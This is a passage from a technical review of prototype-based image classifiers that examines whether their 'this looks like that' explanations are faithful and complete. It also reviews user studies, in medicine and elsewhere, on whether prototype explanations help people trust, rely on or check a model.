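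*Beyond L_2* (Soria, Grastien and colleagues, 2026) reports smaller differences. Its TesNet was more accurate than its ProtoPNet on birds (86.8% versus 83.9%) and on cats and dogs (93.2% versus 89.3%), but slightly less accurate on flowers (81.9% versus 82.8%). The similarity measure is not the only difference between the two models.

Li and colleagues conclude from example heatmaps, which seemed much the same for all versions, that the cosine and probabilistic versions lose none of ProtoPNet's interpretability. Heatmaps cannot reveal a problem with HyperPG, which learns a preferred cosine for each prototype. If that value is 0.6, a patch with a cosine of 0.6 scores higher than one pointing exactly in the prototype's direction, so the explanation "this looks like that" no longer describes the highest scores.

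### Noise and compression

For "this looks like that" to be a good explanation, patches that the network scores as similar should look similar to people, and patches that look similar to people should also get high similarity scores. Hoffmann and colleagues tested both directions on ProtoPNets trained to recognise 200 bird species and built on three different image networks.

In one experiment, researchers altered selected patches of correctly classified photographs to move a prototype's best match to another place. They changed colour values by at most 8/255 of the brightness range, too little for a person to notice. In their main example, a prototype showing a bird's head matched the head in the original photograph, but after the change it matched the bird's stomach with even higher similarity. The networks still classified the altered photographs correctly, so a user who checked only the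 predictions would not have noticed the problem.

The other experiment needed no attacker. The researchers compressed the training images of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves faint artefacts, and did not compress the rest. The same mismatch could arise by accident in a dataset drawn from several sources. They then tested the trained networks on compressed and original versions of photographs of the compressed species, which looked almost the same. The best-matching prototype's activation dropped sharply for the originals, and accuracy fell too. The networks had evidently learned to use the artefacts, but the explanations showed only ordinary-looking parts of birds.

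In both experiments, the activations and weights still added up to the network's score, but the pictures didn't reliably show why the patches matched. A person who sees two beaks side by side will assume that their shape or colour produced the similarity, although it may have come from compression artefacts. Elhadri and colleagues describe a related problem even with clean images, where the explanation doesn't show whether a patch matched because of its colour, shape or texture.

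Both experiments used distance-based networks. With cosine similarity, noise could still affect the scores by changing a vector's direction, but not by changing its length. Lu and colleagues' attack on CLIP, which compares vectors by cosine, shows that tiny changes to an image can alter direction.

Pictures do help when the misleading feature is visible. In one collection of skin photographs, coloured patches appear only next to benign lesions. A PIP-Net trained on these images learned a prototype for the patches, and anyone who looked at that prototype could see the shortcut. Elhadri and colleagues report this case as an example of how these networks tend to learn shortcuts, but it also shows that part prototypes can expose a fault that would stay hidden in an ordinary classifier.

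### Does the highlighted region drive the score?

ProtoPNet marks the matching part of an image with a box. It enlarges the 7 × 7 grid of similarities into a heatmap the size of the image and draws the box around the top 5% of values. On an image 224 pixels wide, each grid cell covers 32 × 32 pixels, so the heatmap's smooth shading comes from the enlargement and contains no finer information.

A more serious problem is that each patch vector depends on more of the image than its own cell. Every layer of the network combines neighbouring areas, so a vector in the last layer can contain information from far outside the box. The network may therefore have matched a crest partly because of the reeds behind it.

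Sacha and colleagues designed a benchmark for this in 2024, which measures how much a prototype's activation changes when the image changes outside the highlighted region. Schlinge and colleagues extended it. They draw the box, add random noise to the pixels outside it, and compute

relative change = |old activation − new activation| / old activation

If the activation drops from 4 to 3, a 25% change, a good part of the match depended on pixels that the explanation left out. They also check whether the best-matching patch moves and whether the method draws the box in a different place the second time. To produce the heatmap, they replaced simple enlargement with a method that traces the activation back through the network's layers to the pixels.

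A small change in this test does not prove that the box is right, because weak noise may leave the background recognisable. It helps to also run the opposite test, removing the region inside the box to see whether the activation falls.

Even if every box were accurate, a few boxes might leave out most of the calculation. For each image, Schlinge and colleagues counted the prototypes whose activation was at least a tenth of the highest. On bird images, the average was 1,348 out of 2,000 prototypes for ProtoPNet and 68 out of 858 for PIP-Net. The threshold is low, and ProtoPNet's similarity formula makes it easy to pass. When the highest activation is 3, a prototype at a distance of 1 still counts. But explanations usually show only a few prototypes, and the many weak activations can add up.

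Some of the missing contributions are negative. ProtoPNet's final weights can be below zero, so a class can lose points when a part is present. On birds, Schlinge and colleagues' networks had about one negative weight for every four positive ones. On a task where each animal image had many labels, such as "stripes" and "tail", they had almost as many negative weights as positive ones. A list of the best matches then explains the prediction poorly, because the prediction also depends on what the image did not match. PIP-Net avoids this by allowing no negative weights.

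ProtoPNet's developers suggested removing background prototypes after training. When Schlinge and colleagues tested this, accuracy on birds fell from 70.2% to 69.1%. They take the drop as a sign that background prototypes matter to the classification, but the evidence is weak because accuracy varied by more than a percentage point between training runs.

### How many activations guarantee a prediction?

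Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, ask whether the prototypes in an explanation are enough to determine the prediction. In the heron example, an explanation with only the top prototype would be that the crest had an activation of 5 and no other prototype had a higher one. A second image could have activations of 5 for the crest, 0 for the neck and 4 for the stork bill. Its heron score would be 5 and its stork score 8, so the network would predict stork. The same explanation fits both images, although the predictions differ.

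An abductive latent explanation is a set of facts about an image's similarities to the prototypes that guarantees the prediction, so any other image for which those facts hold must get the same class. "Latent" refers to the network's internal vectors. The simplest way to build one is to add the similarities one at a time, from highest to lowest, until no other class could have the highest score.

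If the list includes only the crest, the other two activations could be anywhere between 0 and 5. In the worst case, the neck is 0 and the stork bill is 5, which gives heron 5 points and stork 10. Adding the neck's activation of 3 to the list is enough to guarantee that heron scores higher, because the stork bill can then be at most 3, which gives stork at most 6 points and heron 8.

Soria and colleagues applied this to ProtoPNets on seven image datasets, starting with ten prototypes per class. The table shows the average number of activations needed.

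| Dataset | Prototypes at the start | All images | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 8.8 | 8.8 | none in the sample |
| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 41.4 | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| Oxford Pets | 370 | 77.7 | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 2,000 | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Oxford Flowers | 1,020 | 287.7 | 193.6 | 525.5 |
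| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

The average was above ten on every dataset except MNIST. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of the usual ten-prototype explanations for these models are misleading, but the averages alone do not establish this. On Stanford Cars, for example, correct predictions needed 12.3 activations on average, but most could have needed fewer than ten if a few needed very many.

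The guarantee is also strict, because it must hold for every combination of activations that the listed facts allow, including some that no photograph would produce. For example, an image might never have a strong heron crest, no heron neck and a strong stork bill together. A shorter explanation could therefore fail the test and still be reliable for all realistic images. Even so, when it takes more than 200 activations to guarantee how a network classifies a bird, a picture of three matching parts shows only some of the reasons, and the user cannot tell how much it leaves out.

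Wrong predictions needed more activations than correct ones on all six datasets with a comparison. The leading class probably has a smaller lead when the network is wrong, which would explain the difference. Soria and colleagues suggest using the size of the explanation as a warning of uncertainty. A developer would first have to check whether it works better than the gap between the two highest class scores, which is much easier to compute.

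### From distances to angles

An explanation can sometimes be shorter if it uses the positions of the prototypes, because a patch's similarity to one prototype limits its similarity to the others. Suppose a patch is 1 away from the heron crest prototype, which is 5 away from the stork bill prototype. By the triangle inequality, the patch must be between 4 and 6 away from the stork bill prototype.

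These explanations are sets of patch-prototype pairs. On CIFAR-10, where the whole image is a single patch, explanations needed an average of 8.7 pairs, compared with 41.4 activations. On bird images, which have 49 patches each, correct predictions needed 671 pairs and incorrect ones needed all 98,000.

The calculation does not carry over directly to cosine networks, because 1 minus the cosine does not obey the triangle inequality. For three directions at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, this quantity is 0.29 for each of the two short steps but 1 for the whole, which is more than their sum. Angles themselves do obey it. In their 2026 extension, Soria and colleagues therefore use angles and convert the result back. If x is the cosine between a patch and one prototype, and y is the cosine between that prototype and another, the patch's cosine with the other prototype lies between

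xy − √(1 − x²) × √(1 − y²) and xy + √(1 − x²) × √(1 − y²)

For example, if a patch is 20 degrees from the heron crest and the crest is 80 degrees from the stork bill, the patch is between 60 and 100 degrees from the stork bill. Its cosine with the stork bill is then between −0.17 and 0.5.

A single angle often leaves the range too wide. On flower images, explanations for TesNet based on this inequality needed an average of 10,438 pairs, or 64% of all those possible. Soria and colleagues narrowed the range by combining several angles. Each known angle restricts the patch to one region of the sphere of possible directions, so the patch must lie where the regions overlap. Combining angles reduced the average to 187 pairs, about 12 for each of the 16 patches. On bird images, both methods ran out of time.

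Ranking activations from highest to lowest works for any similarity measure, so it can be used to compare networks. The table shows the average number of activations needed.

| Network | Similarity | Flowers | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | distance | 199 | 314 |
| ProtoPNet with Gaussian prototypes | scaled distance | 257 | 95 |
| TesNet | cosine | 295 | 58 |
| PIP-Net | softmax value | 135 | 18 |

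Cosine similarity does not consistently shorten the explanations. TesNet needed far fewer activations than ProtoPNet on birds but more on flowers. On cats and dogs it needed 4.4% of its prototypes, compared with 26.6% for ProtoPNet. Explanation length also varies widely between images. On birds, TesNet needed 58 activations on average, with a standard deviation of 156, so a minority of images with very long explanations must account for much of the average.

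PIP-Net had the shortest explanations on birds and flowers. Most of its weights are zero, so only a few prototypes can affect each class. Soria and colleagues used this sparsity in a method that starts with every prototype that has a nonzero weight for the predicted class. The method needed an average of 103 activations on flowers and 30 on cats and dogs. The softmax also helps keep explanations short, because a patch with a value of 0.9 for one prototype has only 0.1 left for all the others.

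They prefer to compare networks by relative size, the share of all possible facts that an explanation uses. By this measure, the best PIP-Net explanations use only 0.1% to 0.2%. But relative size doesn't measure how much a person has to read. On flowers, the PIP-Net explanation has 250 pairs, whereas a simple list of activations needed 135.

The angle calculation also applies to a cosine prototype layer with one prototype per class. Suppose the class prototypes are 90 degrees apart and an image has a cosine of 0.9 with the heron prototype, which is an angle of 26 degrees. Every other prototype must then be at least 64 degrees from the image, so no other cosine can exceed 0.44. With the earlier values of γ = 20 and m = 0.4, heron gets 10 units of evidence and no other class can get more than 1.1. Any cosine above 0.71 with one prototype would guarantee the prediction. If its prototypes are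 well separated, VI-EDL could therefore have a formally complete explanation consisting of one number. The explanation would be short because the layer does so little, and it wouldn't include a location or an example.

### Repairs and their limits

Elhadri and colleagues reviewed 53 papers on part-prototype networks and sorted the open problems into four groups. Prototypes may be redundant, irrelevant or hard to understand. Training and evaluation methods are unstable and differ from paper to paper. Most networks handle only one kind of task, recognizing closely related classes in small images. Finally, few developers have worked out how people could use the networks safely in practice, a problem none of the 53 papers addressed.

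Many papers have proposed repairs for individual faults:

- To make the highlighted region more accurate, Sacha and colleagues added a loss term that penalises the network if the heatmap changes when only the highlighted part remains visible.
- ProtoPFaith replaces the enlarged grid with Shapley values, which divide a prototype's activation among the pixels according to a fixed set of rules.
- LucidPPN processes colour separately from shape and texture, so the explanation can show which of them produced a match.
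- ProtoConcepts shows several training patches for each prototype, which makes it easier to see what they have in common.
- ProtoPDebug lets people reject misleading prototypes and discourages the network from learning them again. Accuracy can suffer if people reject features that were useful.

PIP-Net addresses the kind of instability that Hoffmann and colleagues found. It is trained to assign two altered versions of the same patch to the same prototype. Schlinge and colleagues compared its stability with that of other networks by changing the brightness, contrast and colour of images, blurring them slightly, and adding noise and mild JPEG compression. PIP-Net's activations and their locations were the most stable. This is expected, because its training included similar changes to colour and lighting. The test does not show how stable PIP-Net would be under changes chosen to mislead it.

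PIP-Net was also the most accurate of these networks on all four of Schlinge and colleagues' datasets. But its highlighted regions overlapped the background more than ProtoPNet's did, so a stable prototype can still represent background, such as the water behind a heron, rather than the object being classified.

Training can also make the explanations unstable, since Elhadri and colleagues note that retraining the same network can produce different prototypes. Given the same photograph of a heron, one network might then explain its classification by the bird's crest, and another, equally accurate, by its neck. Each explanation could be faithful to its network, but neither would identify the features that a heron must have.

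### Five levels of evaluation in medical imaging

In medicine, a misleading explanation could affect a diagnosis. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) surveys 486 studies that use prototypes in medical imaging and analyses 101 of them in detail. Only 26 of the 101 give explicit explanations, 20 with parts of images and 6 with whole cases. Most of the others use prototypes for different purposes, such as learning from few labelled scans. Only four of the 26 test whether their explanations are faithful. The rest show a few selected images, compare heatmaps with expert-marked lesions, or report scores for the prototypes themselves.

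Le and colleagues chose many of the 101 studies for their new designs, so the figures do not describe everyday medical use. They do show that even researchers who develop new prototype methods seldom test the explanations. The survey proposes five levels of evaluation:

| Level | Question |
|---|---|
| 1 | If the network also uses information that bypasses the prototypes, how much does the prediction change without the prototypes? |
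| 2 | Does a prototype's similarity fall when the highlighted region is removed? |
| 3 | Does the prediction change when the prototype is removed? |
| 4 | Do experts find the prototype clinically meaningful? |
| 5 | Do clinicians make better decisions with the explanations than with the predictions alone? |

Levels 2 and 3 test faithfulness, and a network can pass one and fail the other. A prototype might respond to exactly the region in the box but have a weight close to zero, so it hardly affects the diagnosis. Or it might determine the diagnosis while responding to a text marker outside the box.

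None of the four studies covers both level 2 and level 3. One replaced the pixels that a heatmap marked as unimportant and checked the prototype's similarity, which is a level 2 test. Le and colleagues place the other three at level 3, but only one of them, which used PIP-Net, switched prototypes off. Another removed the most important parts of a scan, and the third kept only the patches that best matched the prototypes. Because these two changed the image, the prediction could have changed for reasons unrelated to a particular prototype.

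Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments suggest a further check between levels 2 and 4. A prototype can respond to the highlighted region, affect the prediction and show a part that experts consider meaningful, even though the match depends on compression artefacts within that region. To detect this, a tester has to leave the region in place and change one property at a time, such as colour, texture or file quality.

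VI-EDL would pass levels 1 and 3 almost automatically. All its evidence comes from the class prototypes, and removing the heron prototype would stop it from predicting heron. Level 2 does not apply, because the layer highlights no region. A developer could add a heatmap with a separate method, but would then have to test it the same way as ProtoPNet's boxes. Level 5 requires an experiment with people, and only one of the 101 studies ran such an experiment with clinicians.

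## Do prototype scores help people understand or check a model?

People who use a classifier have to decide whether to accept each prediction. Prototype explanations might improve those decisions, or they might only make people feel better informed. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, the belief that the model will help someone reach a goal. Reliance is behaviour, the extent to which the model's output changes what the person does. Understanding is distinct from both, and one test of it is whether a person can predict the model's output. A doctor who is short of time may rely on a model without trusting it, or trust it without understanding how it works.

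### Estimating the age of a fetus

In Nicolson and colleagues' study, nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated gestational age from 65 ultrasound images of fetal heads. They did this three times, at least a day apart. They saw only the image the first time, the image and a model's estimate the second time, and the image, the estimate and an explanation the third time. The model was a ProtoPNet adapted to choose one of 13 age ranges, most of them about two weeks wide.

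The participants' task was regression, since they gave a number and not a class. Their errors are therefore distances from the true age:

| What the participants saw | Mean error in days |
|---|---|
| Image only | 23.5 |
| Image and model's estimate | 15.7 |
| Image, estimate and explanation | 14.3 |

Seeing the estimate reduced the error by 7.8 days, and seeing the explanation reduced it by another 1.4 days. Only the first improvement was statistically significant. Nicolson and colleagues report a p-value of 0.6 for the second, but they used a test that assumes different people took part in each stage. A paired test on the ten individual changes they list gives a p-value of about 0.35. The 95% confidence interval runs from an improvement of 4.5 days to a worsening of 1.7 days, so the explanations may have had a useful effect that a study of ten people was too small to detect. Practice could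 also account for part of the change, because everyone saw the explanations last.

The effect of explanations varied widely between participants. With explanations, error fell for six participants, by up to 7.1 days, and rose for four, by up to 4.6 days. Those who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to be the ones who had improved. Nothing the researchers recorded beforehand, such as age, clinical experience or opinions of AI, predicted who would benefit.

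Some of the improvement may have little to do with understanding. The model's own mean error was 9.4 days, so most participants could do better just by copying it more often. One participant's estimates fell within the model's range 49% of the time without explanations and 98% of the time with them, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another's agreement with the model dropped from 97% to 69% and their error rose by 4.4 days. That participant said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". But copying does not explain every case, because a third participant also improved by 7.1 days while agreeing with the model only slightly more often (37% instead of 29%).

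Nicolson and colleagues measured reliance by the weight of advice, which is the change in a person's estimate divided by the initial gap between that person's estimate and the model's. If a sonographer first says 20 weeks, the model's estimate is 24 and the sonographer moves to 22, the weight is 2/4, or 0.5. The average weight was 0.65 with the estimate alone and 0.71 with explanations, but the difference was not significant. Average agreement with the statement "I trust the algorithm" fell from 3.3 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, which was also not significant. Participants became slightly more confident in their own estimates.

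More reliance is only desirable when the model's estimate is better than the participant's own. The study therefore also counted appropriate reliance, where a participant moved towards the model's estimate when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, or did not when it was further away. Participants relied on the model appropriately for 65.8% of images without explanations and 69.2% with them, but again the difference was not significant.

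The explanations were fairly complete, since four prototypes covered 80% of the model's calculation on average. The difficulty may have been that the model compared appearances, whereas sonographers normally measure parts of the fetus and compare the results with a growth chart. One participant complained that the heatmaps and boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image".

### When the prediction is wrong

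An explanation that makes people follow a good model more closely may also make them follow its mistakes. *Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2024) tested this with six radiologists, who rated how likely lung nodules on CT scans were to be malignant. For 12 nodules they saw only the model's malignancy rating. For another 12 they also saw its scores for features such as roundness and edge sharpness, and for the last 12 they saw a prototype image for each feature as well. Each feature score in this model comes from the nearest stored prototype (*Proto-Caps*, Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2025), so the images showed what had already determined the scores.

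The researchers chose the cases so that the model was wrong half the time. When the model was right, the radiologists were most accurate with both scores and prototypes. When it was wrong, they were least accurate with both, and scores alone made little difference. Their confidence in wrong predictions also tended to rise as the explanations got longer.

These results are tentative. Each version included only six wrong predictions, so the six radiologists judged wrong predictions only 36 times per version. Each version also used different nodules, and some sets may have been harder than others. The radiologists had one flat image per nodule and no patient history, which may have made them easier to persuade than they would be at work.

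The even split between right and wrong predictions also affects whether explanations appear to help overall. Suppose explanations raise people's accuracy by 5 percentage points when the model is right and lower it by 20 when it is wrong. In a test with equal numbers of each, they would lower average accuracy by 7.5 points. With a model that is right 93% of the time, the accuracy Gallée and colleagues report for theirs, they would raise it by about 3 points. The harm would then fall on the few cases where the model is wrong, which is when a second opinion matters most.

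Studies of other kinds of explanation have also had mixed results. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers 13 studies of how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that explanations made performance worse. Of ten studies of trust and similar attitudes, four found an increase, three a decrease and three no effect. A decrease can be a good result. For example, in some of these studies clinicians lost trust because the explanation came with incorrect advice.

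Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, ran larger tests, each with 50 members of the public recruited online. They compared two prototype methods, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, with two kinds of heatmap, Grad-CAM and BagNet, on photographs of birds. ProtoTree arranges part prototypes in a decision tree, and the heatmaps highlight the areas of an image that count towards a class. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible classes and chose the one they thought was right. The researchers hid the class names so participants could not rely on their knowledge of birds. The table shows percentages, and the last column covers only images the model classified correctly.

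| Method | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Right class chosen out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 |

ProtoPNet's explanations gave some warning of errors. People accepted its correct predictions about 20 percentage points more often than its wrong ones, the largest gap among the four methods. But they still accepted more than half of the wrong predictions, which would make them poor at checking the model.

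Kim and colleagues attribute this acceptance to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for reasons to believe what one has just heard. Their experiment cannot show that the explanations caused it, because no group judged predictions without explanations. Such a group would have had nothing to judge, since the class names were hidden. People may simply assume that a computer is usually right. The researchers left out ProtoPNet's similarity scores and weights to keep the task manageable, so the experiment tested the matching pictures but not the numbers.

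### Do people see the same similarities?

Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments with noise and compression showed that a network's similarity scores can differ from a person's judgments of similarity, and two user studies measured how often they do.

Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate how similar each prototype was to the region it matched. For ProtoTree, these ratings had almost no correlation with the model's scores (0.06). For ProtoPNet, they compared rankings and found correlations of −0.25 and −0.52 in the two tasks. Agreement would produce a negative correlation, presumably because the best match has rank 1, but neither result was statistically significant. Kim and colleagues conclude that people and the model judge similarity differently. The evidence for this is much weaker for ProtoPNet than for ProtoTree, because the reported p-values fit a comparison of only ten points,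 probably the ten prototypes shown for each prediction, and a test with so few points could easily miss a moderate relationship.

In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) asked simpler questions because people use rating scales inconsistently. Online workers looked at two prototypes and marked either, both or neither as showing a relevant part of the animal or car. In a second test, they looked at two pairs, each made up of a prototype and its match in a new image, and marked either, both or neither pair as looking alike. In a third, they guessed which class the model had predicted. The table shows the percentage of prototypes and matches that workers approved, and of predictions they guessed correctly.

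| Network | Prototype shows a relevant part | Match looks similar | Prediction guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 | 85.4 |

Most prototypes made sense to people, but fewer than half of the matches did, whichever network produced them. The matches involved the most important prototypes for each prediction, so weak matches that hardly affected the result do not explain the low figures.

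Cosine similarity does not seem to explain the differences in results. TesNet and Deformable ProtoPNet both use it, but TesNet did best in the first two columns and Deformable ProtoPNet was near the bottom of both. TesNet's training also keeps the prototypes of a class at right angles to each other, which may make it clearer what each one represents.

In this study, Davoodi and colleagues also trained a TesNet with a single prototype per class, as in cosine prototype layers. It distinguished seven groups of dogs, cats and their relatives with about 88% accuracy, but its prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched. The network classifies an image correctly whenever the right prototype is closer than the other six, whether or not a person would recognise a resemblance.

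### Guessing the model's answer

People guessed ProtoPNet's prediction 96% of the time (last column of the table), but this is weaker evidence of understanding than it appears. Workers saw the ten prototypes with the highest activations, each labelled with a class number and a percentage relative to the strongest match. If seven of the ten belonged to class 14 and had high percentages, the answer was almost certainly 14, and a worker could tell this from the labels without looking at the pictures.

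The test therefore shows that people can follow the model's arithmetic when they see the scores. ProtoPool was harder because it shares prototypes between classes, and Davoodi and colleagues listed three class numbers for each prototype. They also used only images for which the ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's prediction. Only 12% of ProtoPool's predictions on birds met this condition.

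With a cosine prototype layer, the same test would be trivial, because anyone could pick the highest cosine without knowing what had produced it.

People's reports of their own understanding cannot reliably replace such tests. Kim and colleagues' participants rated their understanding of the method at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, then at 3.5 after learning how they had done. Several said they had expected to do better, and nobody said the opposite.

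*ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) tested artificial prototypes, which are pictures made by an image generator to strongly activate one feature of a trained classifier. Participants saw an image with two sets of these pictures, one from classes that the image activated strongly and one from random classes, and chose the set that matched better. On everyday photographs, participants chose correctly 73% of the time. However, they could do so by recognising the object in the image, such as a tortoise, without any insight into the classifier.

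The same questionnaire asked which of three methods best reflected the model's decisions. ProDG came out slightly ahead, with an average rank of 1.85, while InfoDisent had 1.95 and EPIC came last with 2.20. Borycki and colleagues report significant differences between ProDG and InfoDisent and between InfoDisent and EPIC, but not between ProDG and EPIC. This cannot be right, because their test applies one threshold to every pair and the gap between ProDG and EPIC is the largest. They also do not give the number of participants, so the preference for ProDG is weak evidence.

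### Unfamiliar scenes in a driving game

The most encouraging result comes from *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026), which tested whether prototypes help people foresee the failures of a program that steers a car in a racing game. The method selects one real game scene to represent each action, such as braking or turning left. Twenty-five people saw these scenes, and another 25 saw only a text saying that the car had learned from millions of simulations and that no explanation was available.

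Both groups then looked at 20 situations and rated how safely the car would drive. Ten were ordinary scenes in which it drove well, and ten had new types of road and red obstacles, where it failed. The groups rated the ordinary scenes similarly, but the group with prototypes rated the scenes in which the car failed as less safe than the other group did.

Unlike Kim and colleagues' study, this one has a comparison group. Its result suggests that prototypes could be useful in practice, because people who know what a model has learned from may notice when a new situation is different. But the car failed in all of the unfamiliar scenes and none of the familiar ones, so a participant could have got everything right by distrusting any scene that looked unlike the prototypes. The experiment does not show that people could tell when the car would fail in a familiar scene or cope with an unfamiliar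 one. The second group's text may also have been reassuring in itself. Vamshi and Yang report no significance test for the difference.

The participants also saw pictures rather than similarity scores, and the program measured similarity by distance, so the result may not apply to cosine scores.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies showed people an evidence total, a value of u or a cosine to a class prototype. The effect of such numbers on users has to be inferred from experiments with pictures, part prototypes and other models. A direct test would need at least three groups, with the same classifier, images and predictions for all of them:

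| Group | Example of what participants see |
|---|---|
| Prediction alone | heron |
| Prediction with calibrated probability | heron, 80% |
| Prediction with prototype scores | heron 0.90, stork 0.62, crane 0.31 |

The second group is essential. If people with prototype scores catch more errors than people with the prediction alone, this might be because a low score makes them more careful, which a probability could do just as well. Only a comparison between the second and third groups can show whether the prototypes help beyond that. The experimenters would first have to calibrate the probability on held-out images, because people who saw an underconfident figure such as 59% beside a clear image of a heron would learn to ignore it.

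A fourth group could see the uncertainty u, and a fifth could see the training images nearest to the winning prototype. Keeping these groups separate would show whether any benefit came from the scores, the uncertainty or the images.

Random assignment would avoid the practice effect in Nicolson and colleagues' study. The images should include both familiar and unusual-looking pictures, such as photographs and sketches of herons, and the model should classify some of each kind correctly and some incorrectly. Participants then couldn't tell whether a prediction was right just from how unusual the picture looked. Some images should show animals that belong to none of the model's classes. Each participant would name the animal before and after seeing the model's output. The researchers could then measure how often participants switched to a correct prediction, how often they switched to a wrong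 one, and how accurate their final answers were.

Trust and understanding need their own measures. A short questionnaire would measure trust. To test understanding, participants could look at altered photographs, such as one of a heron with the water behind it painted out, and predict whether the model would still classify the image as "heron". If participants who saw prototype scores did no better than those who saw only the model's prediction, they would not have learned from the scores what the model responds to.

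People's opinions of explanations can't establish whether the explanations help them understand or check a model. In Kim and colleagues' study, people said they would give up explanations only for a model that was 6.2 percentage points more accurate in low-risk uses and 10.9 points more accurate in high-risk ones, even though they had struggled to detect errors with the explanations. Gallée and colleagues cite an experiment by Silva and colleagues in which people rated probabilities as less explanatory than other formats, including similar cases; even so, probabilities might be better for catching mistakes.

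The experiment would have to be much larger than the studies with clinicians. If people caught 40% of wrong predictions when shown a probability and 50% when shown prototype scores, the researchers would need about 385 independent judgements of wrong predictions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But judgements by the same person tend to be alike. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between them and 12 wrong predictions per person, each group would need about 68 people.

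Researchers should also compare the results with a simple automatic rule, such as rejecting every prediction whose highest cosine is below a fixed threshold. If the rule catches 60% of the errors and people shown the same scores catch 50%, at the same rate of false alarms, a developer would do better to apply the rule and send only the rejected images to a person.
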